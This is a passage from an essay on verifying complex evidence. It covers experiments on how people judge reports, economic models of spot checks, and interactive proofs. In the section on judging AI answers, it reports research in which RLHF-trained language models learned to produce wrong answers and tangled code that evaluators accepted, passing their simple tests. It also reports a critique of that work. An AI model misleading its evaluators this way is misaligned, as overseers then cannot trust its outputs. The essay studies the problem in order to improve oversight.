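Jin and colleagues then tested how much each error explains, using a structural model that simulates how a principal turns a report into a guess. The simulated principal starts with the actual mix of numbers behind long reports, makes adding mistakes as often as players did in the test, and allows correctly for both. It also sometimes guesses at random, at a rate estimated from short reports. The researchers added naivety and overconfidence at the levels they had measured and compared the simulated guesses with the real ones. The table gives the average guess minus the secret number, for long reports that principals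 answered in time.

| | Secret number 1–3 | 4–7 | 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real players | 0.77 | 0.10 | −0.89 |
| Model with neither error | 0.71 | −0.18 | −1.66 |
| With naivety | 0.73 | −0.15 | −1.55 |
| With overconfidence | 0.75 | 0.02 | −0.90 |
| With both | 0.76 | 0.03 | −0.89 |

Guesses about the low numbers reveal little, because even an unbiased principal tends to guess too high. Nobody can guess below 1, so every wrong guess about a 1 is too high. Guesses about the middle and high numbers are more informative. An unbiased principal who gets a total of 5 or 8 from a long report should often guess lower, but real principals mostly stuck with their totals. Overconfidence explains nearly all of this, with naivety contributing little.

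The model probably attributes too much to overconfidence. It represents all players by one average principal with an average error rate, so it treats the justified confidence of players who add unusually well as overconfidence. Comparisons between individuals are less prone to this problem, and they link both overconfidence and naivety to over-guessing. Each answer that a player wrongly claimed on the test was associated with over-guessing by about 0.24 more in the game, and each point of naivety was associated with a similar increase.

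Naivety does not seem to be the main problem, because principals still guessed too high after being told how suspicious to be. Seventy players did another set of sums after learning exactly how often each number would occur. When the answer was 1, their guesses were too high by 0.95 on average, compared with 1.33 in the game. That difference is too small to show that the information helped in a group of this size.

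Naivety seems to matter more when agents withhold information. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) reports a game in which agents could disclose or hide a number from 1 to 5. Principals who saw no number guessed close to 3, the average of all five, although agents mostly hid the low ones. When agents had two numbers and could disclose just one, they expected principals to become more suspicious of the other, but principals did not. The agents disclosed 33 percent of their 1s and 2s, up from 17 percent with a single number.

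Naivety and overconfidence call for different remedies. A warning about the agent's motives may help a naive principal, but an overconfident one may accept the warning and still trust their own reading. Overconfident principals may also go without tools that would help them. Jin and colleagues expect that overconfident players would undervalue a calculator if they had to pay for it.

### From content to credentials

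Unlike players in the number game, who knew nothing about the agent they faced, jurors can consider who is testifying. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, tested whether jurors rely more on who is testifying when they cannot follow the testimony. They showed 54 adults from the Princeton area a one-hour video of a trial in which a worker claimed that industrial chemicals called PCBs had caused his cancer. One scientist testified for him and one for the company.

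The worker's expert gave the same evidence in either technical or everyday language, speaking of "hepatomegaly" in one version and liver disease in the other. Four graduate students in molecular biology confirmed that the two versions were equivalent in content. His credentials were also either strong, with degrees from famous universities and 45 articles, or more modest. The company's expert always had strong credentials and spoke technically.

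| Testimony | Credentials | Jurors | Verdicts for the worker | Average estimate that PCBs caused the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Strong | 12 | 91% | 96% |
| Technical | Modest | 16 | 64% | 49% |
| Everyday | Strong | 14 | 64% | 53% |
| Everyday | Modest | 12 | 83% | 70% |

Jurors found the expert much more convincing with strong credentials when his testimony was hard to follow. When he spoke plainly, they found him somewhat more convincing with modest credentials, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

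The verdicts are weaker evidence than the reported *p*-value suggests. Cooper and colleagues describe the difference between 91 and 64 percent as highly significant, with a *p*-value of 0.001. But the percentages imply counts of 11 of 12 jurors and 10 of 16, and the test they name, Fisher's exact test, gives a *p*-value of about 0.18 for those counts. The probability estimates are stronger evidence because they use more information from each juror and show a much larger difference.

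Relying on credentials can be rational, but the size of the effect is hard to defend. For one juror's confidence that PCBs caused the cancer to move from 49 to 96 percent, the new evidence would have to be about 24 times as likely if they had caused it as if they had not, and a better CV is hardly that informative.

Cooper and colleagues conclude that jurors relied mainly on content when they could understand it. But the experiment never varied the quality of the arguments, so it shows only that credentials mattered less when jurors could understand the content. To show that plain language helps jurors judge content, it would also have needed to test a bad argument in plain language. Jurors' memory didn't indicate how well they understood the content either. They averaged 7.3 out of 10 on a true-or-false test, where guessing would have scored 5, with no clear difference between the groups.

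Unlike real juries, these jurors saw no cross-examination in the video and did not discuss the case before deciding. In *Science in the Jury Box*, a mock-trial study of DNA evidence, jurors understood more after deliberating, and more educated jurors understood more than less educated ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* concludes that cross-examination and opposing experts only sometimes help jurors see flaws in research. The legal scholar Valerie Hans recommends giving jurors tutorials and letting them take notes and ask questions.

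### Judging answers from AI

Every report in the number game was true, whereas an AI system's answer may be false. But the principal's problem is closely related, because someone who can't tell a correct argument from an incorrect one gains little from getting a correct one.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this question. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models. People judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly. This may teach the first model to produce outputs that look correct but are not.

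Wen and colleagues had people judge outputs from before and after this training, without telling them which were which. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, while the model argued for one of them. In the other, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. For the passages, the experiment used two scoring models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, it used passing the two easiest tests as a stand-in for human approval.

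| Task | Judgements that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, specific scoring | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Passages, general scoring | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Programs | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

Training barely made the models more accurate, but people approved of their outputs more often afterward. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They spent at least as long on the later outputs, so they had not become careless. The incorrect programs were harder to read after training, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators relied on a few simple tests, which the model had learned to pass.

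In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the training set-up caused much of the effect. In the passage task, the scoring model was not given the passage, so it could reward arguments only for sounding good. The model being trained received so little of each passage that it could not have worked out the answer in about 87 percent of cases. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of realistic supervision, but their paper does not mention these restrictions.

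Chandna and colleagues reran the general-scoring version with full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, but in the original it had stayed near 50. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the model no longer raised its score in ways that reduced accuracy. So the missing text explains much of the failure to learn, but probably not the whole original result. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. In the programming task, about a third of the prompts were cut short, and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense code.

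This criticism undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, but it does not change how badly people judged the outputs they saw. Even before the models were trained with RLHF, evaluators were wrong in 31 to 43 percent of cases.

More recent studies have tested whether explanations help. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) showed people AI answers they could not check. Some groups also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering, and others saw a summary of the trace or an explanation written after the answer. Reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was correct.

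An explanation is useless as evidence if it makes people accept more answers whether or not they are correct. Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, and people accept 60 percent of its answers regardless of quality. They accept 18 wrong answers. If explanations raise acceptance to 80 percent for right and wrong answers alike, people accept 24 wrong answers, and still only 70 percent of the answers they accept are correct.

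*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in a model's reasoning. Readers who agreed with the model and trusted it more found fewer errors. The paper interprets this as a sign that readers' trust depends more on whether they agree with the conclusion than on whether the reasoning is sound. Readers may also have trusted the model more because they missed errors that would have given them a reason to trust it less.

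People are especially likely to accept a wrong answer when they could not have answered the question themselves. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used 30 two-choice questions. On half of them, people's accuracy was between 38 and 58 percent, close to chance. The experimenters predicted that an assistant's true claims would have more effect than its false ones, but their test did not support this.

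### Expert readers with time and tools

We can't infer much about experts from the size of the errors in the number game, because a spreadsheet would remove those errors. Overconfidence is more likely to carry over to experts. Jin and colleagues cite earlier findings that people overestimate their own performance more as tasks get harder. Their players also learned the right answer within a minute or so, whereas an investor may wait years to find out whether a forecast was sound. Honest agents outside the game sometimes need a long report, but nobody in the game did.

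More time and real stakes do not ensure that people judge complex information well. Jin and colleagues cite a study of 23,894 employees at a US firm who had to choose a health plan. Most chose a plan that was worse than another available plan whatever their medical needs, and overspent by the equivalent of 24 percent of their premiums. The employees were not insurance experts, but working out the better plan took little more than arithmetic.

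Wen and colleagues' answer keys show that more time and better tools help people judge accurately. For the passages, the correct answer was the one that three to five people had agreed on without a time limit. For the programs, a correct solution had to pass an average of 34 tests, while evaluators in a pilot study wrote between two and three simple ones. Much of the error in these tasks therefore came from rushing and too little testing. A principal who can arrange a slower review could avoid such errors, but only where a slower review would settle the question.

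Even experts can judge evidence poorly. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44 percent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct assessments. At these rates, if a quarter of the assessments were wrong, about 60 percent of the experts' objections would be justified, and about 17 percent of the assessments they accepted would still be wrong. The experts also rarely acted on their doubts, revising 21 percent of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17 percent where it was right.

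A principal can use the same method to learn how much to trust its own reviewers, by planting known errors in a sample of the material and counting how many the reviewers catch. Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, but the count is a better guide than the reviewers' confidence.

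## Can checking one part of the evidence reveal the rest?

Checking one part of the evidence can reveal all the rest when each part adds its own share to the total. It reveals much less when one bad part makes the others worthless, as a false step does in a proof. Economists have studied this with a model in which a principal can understand any part perfectly but has time to check only one. The agent knows all the parts and can claim anything about them.

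### One check and a yes-or-no decision

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) describes a judge who wants to release a suspect only if two witness statements contradict each other, but who has time to investigate only one witness. The suspect's lawyer knows what both witnesses said and claims that their statements contradict each other, but wants the suspect released whether or not they do.

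Suppose two witnesses each named one of ten possible hours for the crime, and all 100 combinations are equally likely. A judge who always releases the suspect makes ten mistakes per 100 cases, one for each matching pair. If the lawyer can predict which witness the judge will investigate, the best rule still makes nine mistakes. When both witnesses said three o'clock, the lawyer truthfully describes the statement the judge will check and claims that the other witness said five. The judge could instead ask for an account of both statements and then toss a coin to choose which witness to investigate. Any false claim of a contradiction has to misstate at least one statement, so the check exposes it at least half the time, and mistakes fall to five. Spot checks of human judgements rely on the same uncertainty about what the checker will look at.

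Random checking is not always necessary. Suppose an employer wants to hire a worker whose scores in two earlier jobs, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, add up to at least 1. If the employer ignores what the worker says, calls one former boss and hires if that score is at least one half, the decision is wrong 25 percent of the time. If the worker chooses which boss the employer calls, and needs a score of at least two thirds, errors fall to about 17 percent. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule, random or not, does better. Randomness helps again when there are three references, each good or bad, and the employer wants at least two good ones. If the worker names two references and the employer calls one of them at random, the decision is wrong 19 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent under the best non-random rule.

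Some errors are unavoidable because a bad applicant can make the same claims as a good one. Suppose one applicant has two good references, a second has only the first reference good, and a third has only the second good. The second and third applicants can both claim two good references, and the employer exposes them only by calling the bad one. Glazer and Rubinstein show that, under any rule, the probabilities of misjudging each of the three applicants add up to at least 1. When the evidence has two parts, however, the best rule is wrong at most a third of the time overall.

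### How one test can reveal two skills

An employer who wants to know how good a candidate is, not just whether to hire them, can sometimes learn everything from one test. *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) gives the example of a firm that values a programmer at the sum of two skills, math (*x*) and coding (*y*). The candidate knows their own level in both and wants the firm to believe the sum is as high as possible. The firm can test only one skill.

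The firm asks the candidate to report *p* = *x*/(*x* + *y*), the share of the total that comes from math. It then gives the math test with probability *p* and the coding test otherwise. A candidate with *x* = 0.6 and *y* = 0.3 should report 2/3, which implies that the math skill is twice the coding skill. The firm can then work out both skills from either test. If the math test shows 0.6, the firm infers that coding is 0.3, and if the coding test shows 0.3, it infers that math is 0.6.

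The candidate might report 1/2 to look more balanced. The firm would then assume that the two skills are equal and estimate their total at 1.2 after a math test or 0.6 after a coding test. The two tests are equally likely, so the average estimate is 0.9, the same as if the candidate had told the truth.

| Reported *p* | Believed total after math test | Believed total after coding test | Average |
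|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 (true) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1/2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3/4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

This works because the firm's estimate of the total is always the test score divided by the probability of that test. Taking the average multiplies each estimate by the same probability, which leaves 0.6 from math and 0.3 from coding whatever the candidate reports. The firm doesn't need to know how skills are distributed among candidates.

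On average, the candidate neither gains nor loses by lying. A candidate who dislikes risk will prefer to tell the truth, because lying turns a certain 0.9 into a gamble. But if the firm hires only candidates whose total it believes to be at least 1, this candidate will not get the job by telling the truth and has an even chance of getting it by reporting 1/2. The method therefore fails for the yes-or-no decisions that Glazer and Rubinstein study.

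### When one bad part spoils the whole

In Carroll and Egorov's general result, whether the principal can learn everything from one check depends on *V*, the agent's payoff from what the principal comes to believe. Full learning is possible if *V* is submodular, meaning that improving one part never adds more when the other parts are better, but not if *V* is strictly supermodular, meaning that each part raises the value of the others. With two parts, full learning is possible if and only if the two together are never worth more than the sum of what each would be worth with the other at zero. This condition holds when the payoff is a simple sum. It also holds when the payoff depends only on the better skill, in which case the firm can just test whichever skill the candidate claims is higher.

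One test isn't enough when a candidate's value is the product of the two skills, *V* = *xy*. A candidate with 0.6 in math and 0.3 in coding is worth 0.18, but one with 0.6 in math and no coding is worth nothing. The second candidate loses nothing by claiming to have the first one's skills, because the worst the firm can do to a liar is treat them as worthless. To deter this lie, the firm would have to test coding every time someone claims 0.6 and 0.3. But a candidate with no math and 0.3 in coding could tell the same lie, so the firm would also have to test math every time, which it can't do with only one test per candidate.

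A proof loosely resembles this product, although the model is about an agent's measurable qualities, not steps of reasoning. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a single false one makes it worthless. Any step could be the only false one, so the principal would have to check every step every time to rule out an error.

*Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025) suggests that a single check achieves little here. It models a seller whose product has several attributes, each good or bad, and a buyer who can check one before deciding whether to buy. In any equilibrium, the probability of a sale can rise at most in proportion to the number of good attributes. If the steps of a proof were attributes like these, a principal who always accepted a flawless proof of 1,000 steps would also accept one with a single false step at least 99.9 percent of the time. The bound follows from the agent's incentives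 alone, so a cleverer rule for choosing the step would not help. Even a principal who could check 100 steps at random would miss a single false one 90 percent of the time. By contrast, an auditor who checked 100 of 1,000 invoices at random would learn a good deal about the rest, as long as each wrong invoice costs only its own amount.

A large enough fine would deter an agent from submitting a proof it knows is flawed. Suppose the agent gains 1 from approval and knows that one of the proof's 1,000 steps is false. If the principal checks one step at random and rejects the proof when that step is false, a fine of more than 999 for rejection means the agent loses on average by submitting it. The fine also gives the agent a reason to look for mistakes, but it does not help the principal find one that the agent has overlooked.

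### Paying for an accurate answer

In *Computational principal-agent problems*, Azar and Micali (2018) let the principal design the agent's payment freely. The principal wants a number that depends on many inputs, each of which the agent can find out more easily. In one example, the inputs are the results of 100 experiments, each of which takes the agent a day and the principal a year. The principal could promise to repeat all 100 with some small probability and pay a very large sum if the agent's answer proves right. But the agent should refuse, because repeating them would take the principal 100 years, and the principal would die before finishing.

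If the answer is a sum or an average, repeating one experiment is enough. Suppose each result lies between 0 and 1 and the agent reports the average. The principal picks one experiment at random and repeats it. If the result is 0.7, the principal then holds a lottery with a 70 percent chance of winning. Given the random choice of experiment and the lottery, the overall chance of winning equals the true average of all 100 results. The agent's report is therefore a forecast of that chance, and the principal can pay for it with a scoring rule, a formula that pays a forecaster most, on average, for stating the true probability.

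The incentive is weak unless the payment is very large. Azar and Micali's rule pays between 0 and 2 for a forecast like this, and an error of 0.1 in the average reduces the payment by only 0.02. An agent who runs 99 experiments and guesses the last result loses far less than that. If the results are independent, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the agent prefers to run the last experiment only when the payment is scaled up to more than 800 times the cost of all 100 experiments. The principal can recover most of this payment by charging a fee in advance, but only if the agent can afford it.

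Products are again harder. Azar and Micali prove that if the agent sends only one message, no payment rule induces it to report the product of all the inputs correctly unless the principal checks every input. A second round of questions solves the problem, at least approximately. For positive numbers, logarithms turn the product into a sum. More generally, a theorem by the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov shows that any continuous function of *n* inputs can be built from 2*n* + 1 such sums. The agent first reports the final answer. The principal then asks for the value of one of the sums, picked at random, and checks a single input to it. By making the payments large enough, the principal can get an answer as close to the truth as it likes.

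The agent might misstate the sum to make its first answer look better, so the payment for the sum must be much larger than the payment for the answer, and larger still if the principal wants more accuracy. These payments account for the contrast with Carroll and Egorov's result, in which the firm cannot offer bonuses or impose fines and a candidate's reward depends only on what the firm ends up believing. Azar and Micali used similar payments in earlier work on rational proofs, which reward an agent for the correct result of a long computation.

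### Will the principal stick to the rule?

Most of these results assume that the principal commits to a checking rule before the agent speaks. After hearing a convincing account, the principal may be tempted to check something else, or nothing. Glazer and Rubinstein found, to their surprise, that the principal still has no reason to depart from their best rule when the agent responds to it in a suitable way.

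In Carroll and Egorov's example, the firm expects to learn the same total from either test, so it might as well choose one at random. If it asks the candidate for both skills and believes the answer, even a slightly costly test seems pointless, and candidates who foresee this can lie. If it asks only for the ratio of the two skills, it still needs a test to find out how good the candidate is. Asking for the ratio is also more forgiving, because a firm that asks for both skills and treats every mismatch as a lie would reject an honest candidate who had slightly misjudged one of them.

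Ball and Gao assume no commitment and ask what the agent, here a seller, can gain by influencing which attribute the buyer checks. The seller names a few attributes as the best ones, and the buyer checks one of them at random and buys if it is good. In their numerical example, a product has four attributes, each worth 1 if good, and the number of good ones is equally likely to be anything from zero to four. At a price of 2, a buyer who gets no advice checks any attribute and buys half the time. If the seller names the two best attributes, sales rise to 70 percent, but the buyer still gains 0.5 on average. At a price of 1.8, the advice also raises the buyer's average gain, but only from 0.60 to 0.64. At prices above about 2.33, the seller can't gain from talking because the buyer would want to check an attribute that the seller had left out.

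### What people do with a single check

People given one check use it fairly well, according to an experiment with 540 participants in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2023). An agent saw two cards, each numbered from 1 to 9, and told a principal what they were, truthfully or not. In the main version, a hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11. The agent earned a point whenever the principal accepted the hand, and the principal earned one for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one.

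Principals who saw neither card were right 52 percent of the time, slightly less than the 56 percent they would have achieved by rejecting everything. They were right 78 percent of the time when they could choose one card to see and 77 percent when the agent chose it, a difference that is not statistically significant. In the best theoretical equilibrium, the principal accepts any hand that contains a 7 or higher and is right 81 percent of the time in both cases.

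The scores were similar, but behaviour differed depending on who chose the card. When agents chose, they showed the higher card 96 percent of the time, and principals then judged mainly by its value. When principals chose, they checked the higher claim only 65 percent of the time and seemed more interested in catching lies. They accepted most hands in which the claim they checked was true, even if the card was low. Agents were also more honest than their incentives required, admitting to about 19 percent of bad hands when the principal chose the card.

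The table gives the share of correct decisions that various rules would have achieved against the claims these agents actually made.

| Principal's rule | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Reject everything | 56% |
| Check a random card, accept if it is 6 or higher | 75% |
| Check a random card, accept if the claim is true and the claimed total is at least 11 | 79% |
| Check the higher claim, accept if the card is 7 or higher | 82% |
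| Check the higher claim, accept if it is true, the card is 7 or higher and the claimed total is at least 11 | 85% |

The players' own 78 percent is close to what they would have got by checking at random and accepting any reported good hand whose checked claim was true. The most successful rule in the table is predictable, which fits Glazer and Rubinstein's finding that randomizing is unnecessary when two parts have to add up to a threshold. Its advantage over the theoretical 81 percent comes from agents who admitted to bad hands or misstated their higher card, and would have disappeared with more calculating agents.

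### Dividing evidence into parts

The players knew there were exactly two cards and knew how to combine them. Complex evidence often comes without a complete list of its parts or a formula for their combined value. If the agent writes the list, it can leave out the doubtful part, and checking the listed parts will not reveal the omission.

Using the wrong formula can also make lying profitable. Suppose the programmer's salary depends on math plus twice coding, but the firm still asks for *x*/(*x* + *y*) and uses it as the probability of a math test. If the candidate honestly reports 2/3, the firm values them correctly at 1.2. If they report 0.4, the firm values them at 2.4 after a math test and 0.8 after a coding test, for an expected value of 1.44. The firm should have asked for the share of the salary formula that comes from math, which is one half for this candidate.

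The models also assume that a part means something on its own. In the bank's payments software, two files may each look correct and still not work together. Suppose that each file uses one of ten date formats, that the two have to match, and that all 100 combinations are equally likely. Always rejecting the software is a mistake only in the ten cases where the formats match. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, for this kind of problem, no rule based on checking one part does better. An agent with mismatched files can name the true format of one and claim that the other uses it too. Checking one of the two files at random would catch this lie half the time, but 90 of the 100 combinations are mismatched, so the bank would wrongly accept 45 of them on average. The engineers could run the two files together and check the pair as a single part, but a program with 1,000 files has 499,500 pairs.

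## How can a weak checker verify a computation it cannot follow?

A weak checker can verify a computation it cannot follow if it asks random questions that anyone defending a false answer will almost certainly fail. Ordinary spot checks usually miss a single false step in a long proof. To avoid this, computer scientists combine all the parts before checking, or have the agent rewrite the evidence, so that an error in one place shows up almost everywhere. They call the principal the verifier and the agent the prover.

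### Checking a matrix product

Suppose a prover multiplies two matrices (tables of numbers), *A* and *B*, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and gives a checker the result, *C*. Each of the million entries in *C* combines a row of *A* with a column of *B* and takes 1,000 multiplications, so redoing the work by the schoolbook method would take a billion multiplications.

Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster check in 1977. The verifier tosses a coin 1,000 times to make a random list *r* of zeros and ones. It multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares the answer with *C* times *r*. If *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, the two lists match. This takes only three multiplications of a matrix by a list (Raskhodnikova, 2022, *Randomness in Computing*), which here means about 3 million ordinary multiplications.

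For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover reports a matrix *C* with 51 instead of 50. If *r* is (1, 1), then *Br* is (11, 15) and *A*(*Br*) is (41, 93), but *Cr* is (41, 94), so the verifier rejects. If *r* is (1, 0), the zero cancels the column with the wrong entry, and the verifier misses the error. The verifier catches the error with two of the four possible lists.

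The test catches any wrong matrix at least half the time. If an entry is wrong and every coin toss except the one for its column is held fixed, switching that toss from 0 to 1 changes the two sides by different amounts, so they can match for at most one of the two values. Twenty tests with fresh coin tosses therefore miss an error less than once in a million. They take 60 million multiplications, 6 percent of the work of redoing the product.

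A verifier could instead use the 3 million multiplications to recalculate 3,000 randomly chosen entries of *C*. If only one entry were wrong, this would find it 0.3 percent of the time. Freivalds' test is much more likely to catch the error because it adds up about half of the entries in every row.

Larger random numbers make the test stronger still. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) describes a version that replaces the zeros and ones with the powers 1, *r*, *r*² and so on of a single random number. It does all arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime. If the prime is just over a trillion, one test has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of missing an error.

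### Completeness and soundness

Freivalds' test involves no conversation, because the prover only has to supply *C*. Harder claims require an exchange of questions and answers. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced such interactive proofs in 1985, and László Babai did so independently. The prover makes a claim, the two sides exchange messages, and the verifier, who makes random choices along the way, accepts or rejects the claim. An interactive proof has to meet two conditions:

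- Completeness: if the claim is true and the prover follows the rules, the verifier accepts with probability at least 2/3.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/3, whatever the prover does.

MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) point out that these thresholds are arbitrary, because repetition can make both kinds of error as rare as the verifier likes. In many protocols, the verifier always accepts a true claim from an honest prover, so it can run the protocol 13 times and accept only if every run succeeds. This brings the chance of accepting a false claim below one in a million.

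Soundness is a much stronger guarantee than any in the economic models of disclosure, where what a principal could conclude depended on how much it trusted the agent and what the agent stood to gain. Soundness limits the probability that the verifier accepts a false claim. That probability comes entirely from the verifier's own random choices, and the limit holds for every false claim and every prover, however clever or malicious, as long as the prover cannot predict those choices. A weaker kind of protocol, called an argument, also assumes that the prover has too little computing power to break a code.

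### The sum-check protocol

The most important interactive proof checks a sum with too many terms to add up. Suppose a bank releases a payment if both of its managers approve it or if the director does. Let *x* and *y* be the managers' decisions and *z* the director's, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The prover claims that 5 of the 8 combinations release the payment. Eight combinations are easy to check by hand, but a rule with 60 approvers would have more than a billion billion.

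The first step is to turn the rule into a polynomial. "*a* and *b*" becomes *ab*, and "*a* or *b*" becomes *a* + *b* − *ab*, which gives

*g*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = *xy* + *z* − *xyz*.

The polynomial *g* equals 1 for combinations that release the payment and 0 for the others, so the prover's claim is that *g* adds up to 5 over the eight combinations. The rule has no meaning when *x* is 7, but the polynomial still has a value there. These extra points help the checker because two different polynomials of low degree can agree at only a few points, so if a prover lies about a polynomial, a random point will almost certainly reveal a difference.

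In the first round, the verifier asks what *g* adds up to over the four combinations of *y* and *z*, leaving *x* as an unknown. An honest prover answers *x* + 2. This equals 2 when *x* is 0 and 3 when *x* is 1, which add up to 5, as they should. The verifier then sets *x* to a random whole number from 0 to 100, say 7. Since *x* + 2 is now 9, the prover is committed to a smaller claim, that *g*(7, *y*, *z*) adds up to 9 over the four combinations. The second and third rounds do the same for *y* and then *z*. Every variable then has a number, so the verifier can work out *g* for itself.

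Now suppose the prover claims that the total is 6. It cannot send *x* + 2, because the verifier would see that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. It has to send a false polynomial, such as 2*x* + 2, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 6. At 7 this polynomial equals 16 instead of the correct 9, so the prover has to defend another false total in the next round.

| Round | True polynomial | False polynomial | Random number | True value | Claimed value |
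|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* + 2 | 2*x* + 2 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| 2 | 7*y* + 1 | 14*y* + 1 | 4 | 29 | 57 |
| 3 | 28 − 27*z* | 28 + *z* | 3 | −53 | 31 |

The verifier sees only what the prover sends, and each false polynomial agrees with the claim before it. The verifier therefore detects the lie only at the end, when it calculates *g*(7, 4, 3) = 28 + 3 − 84 = −53, which does not match the claimed 31.

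The prover's lie goes undetected only if a random number falls where the true and false polynomials agree. In this example both are straight lines, which cross at most once, so the chance is at most 1 in 101 per round and about 3 percent overall. If the verifier picks from a trillion numbers, the overall chance is at most three in a trillion.

The prover must send each message before learning the random number that the verifier will use to check it. A prover who knew in advance that the first random number would be 7 could send (12*x* + 33)/13. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, and at 7 it equals 9, the true value. The prover could then answer honestly for the rest of the exchange, and the verifier would accept the false total.

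Thaler notes that a record of the conversation with a prover may not convince anyone else. An engineer who has questioned a prover can show the bank's board the whole exchange, but the board has to trust that the engineer chose the numbers at random after hearing each answer. A standard remedy is to calculate the numbers from the earlier messages with a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles those messages unpredictably. Anyone can then check the record, but the check is reliable only if the prover cannot exploit the hash function.

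The protocol also lets a party host check an agent's claim that exactly 300 of the 1,048,576 possible guest lists, drawn from 20 possible guests, meet all the conditions. Suppose there are 50 conditions, each about two guests, and every guest appears in five of them. The agent sends about 120 numbers over 20 rounds. The host checks 20 sums and evaluates the polynomial once, which takes a few hundred steps on a calculator. If the random numbers are drawn from a trillion possible values, the chance that a false total passes is at most one in ten billion.

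The prover does much more work, evaluating the polynomial about 6 million times, which takes a computer a few seconds. But every extra guest doubles that work and adds only one round for the host. With 60 guests, the host could still check the answer in an afternoon, but the prover would need several billion billion evaluations.

### What can an interactive proof establish?

For a few years after 1985, it was unclear whether interactive proofs could do much more than written ones. *Lecture Notes 22* records two discouraging results from 1987, then a breakthrough on December 13, 1989, when Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan announced an interactive proof for counting problems like the host's. Thirteen days later, Adi Shamir extended the method to a far larger class of problems.

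Shamir (1992) proved in *IP = PSPACE* that a verifier with randomness and interaction can check, in polynomial time, exactly the claims that a computer can settle with polynomial memory. Polynomial means growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The computer may need exponentially more time than the verifier. For example, suppose the claim is that the first player in a board game can force a win within 50 moves. If the opponent always has ten possible replies, a written strategy might have to cover 10^50 lines of play, while the number of messages in an interactive proof grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

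This requires little computation from the verifier but a great deal from the prover. According to MIT, Shamir's prover needs at least 2 to the power *S* log *S* steps to justify a computation that uses *S* units of memory. For 1,000 units, the number of steps has about 3,000 digits, even if the original computation took only a million steps. The theorem shows what a prover with unlimited computing power could convince a verifier of, but no real machine could serve as that prover.

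The result also requires the whole computation to be available as a polynomial. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) explains that the result does not extend to computations that use an oracle. An oracle is a source of answers, such as human judgement, that the verifier can query but not inspect.

### Reading a few symbols of a proof

The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem applies to written proofs that a verifier could check in full. Arora, Lund and colleagues showed in *Proof Verification and the Hardness of Approximation Problems* that a prover can rewrite any such proof so that the verifier needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. The verifier always accepts a correct proof, and it rejects any purported proof of a false claim at least half the time.

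*Small PCPs with Low Query Complexity* reduces what the checker must read to 16 bits of the proof, with a chance of rejecting a false claim as close to one half as desired. Repeating the check twenty times would take 320 bits, about as much as 40 typed characters, and would miss a false claim about once in a million times.

So few bits are enough because of how the proof is written. *Probabilistically checkable proofs* (Sudan, 2009) explains that random checks can reveal errors only if the prover uses a carefully chosen format. This format is so redundant that if no valid proof exists, any attempt at one will contain errors in many places. In *Small PCPs with Low Query Complexity*, the length of the rewritten proof grows slightly faster than the cube of the original length, so a proof of a million symbols could become one of more than a billion billion. Later constructions come much closer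 to the original length.

The verifier checks only whether the theorem has a valid proof of at most a certain length in a certain formal system. A true theorem without such a proof would fail the test.

The prover must also be unable to change the proof once the questions start. A journal referee who holds the manuscript can check a few random symbols, but if the referee had to telephone the author for them, the author could make up answers that fit. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), in *Delegating Computation*, note that this is difficult to guarantee over a network. If the prover sends the whole proof, the verifier has to receive and store an enormous file to read 40 characters of it. In 1992, Joe Kilian avoided this by having the prover first send a short cryptographic fingerprint of the proof, then reveal only the symbols the verifier asks for, along with evidence that they match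 the fingerprint. But the guarantee then holds only against provers who cannot break the cryptography.

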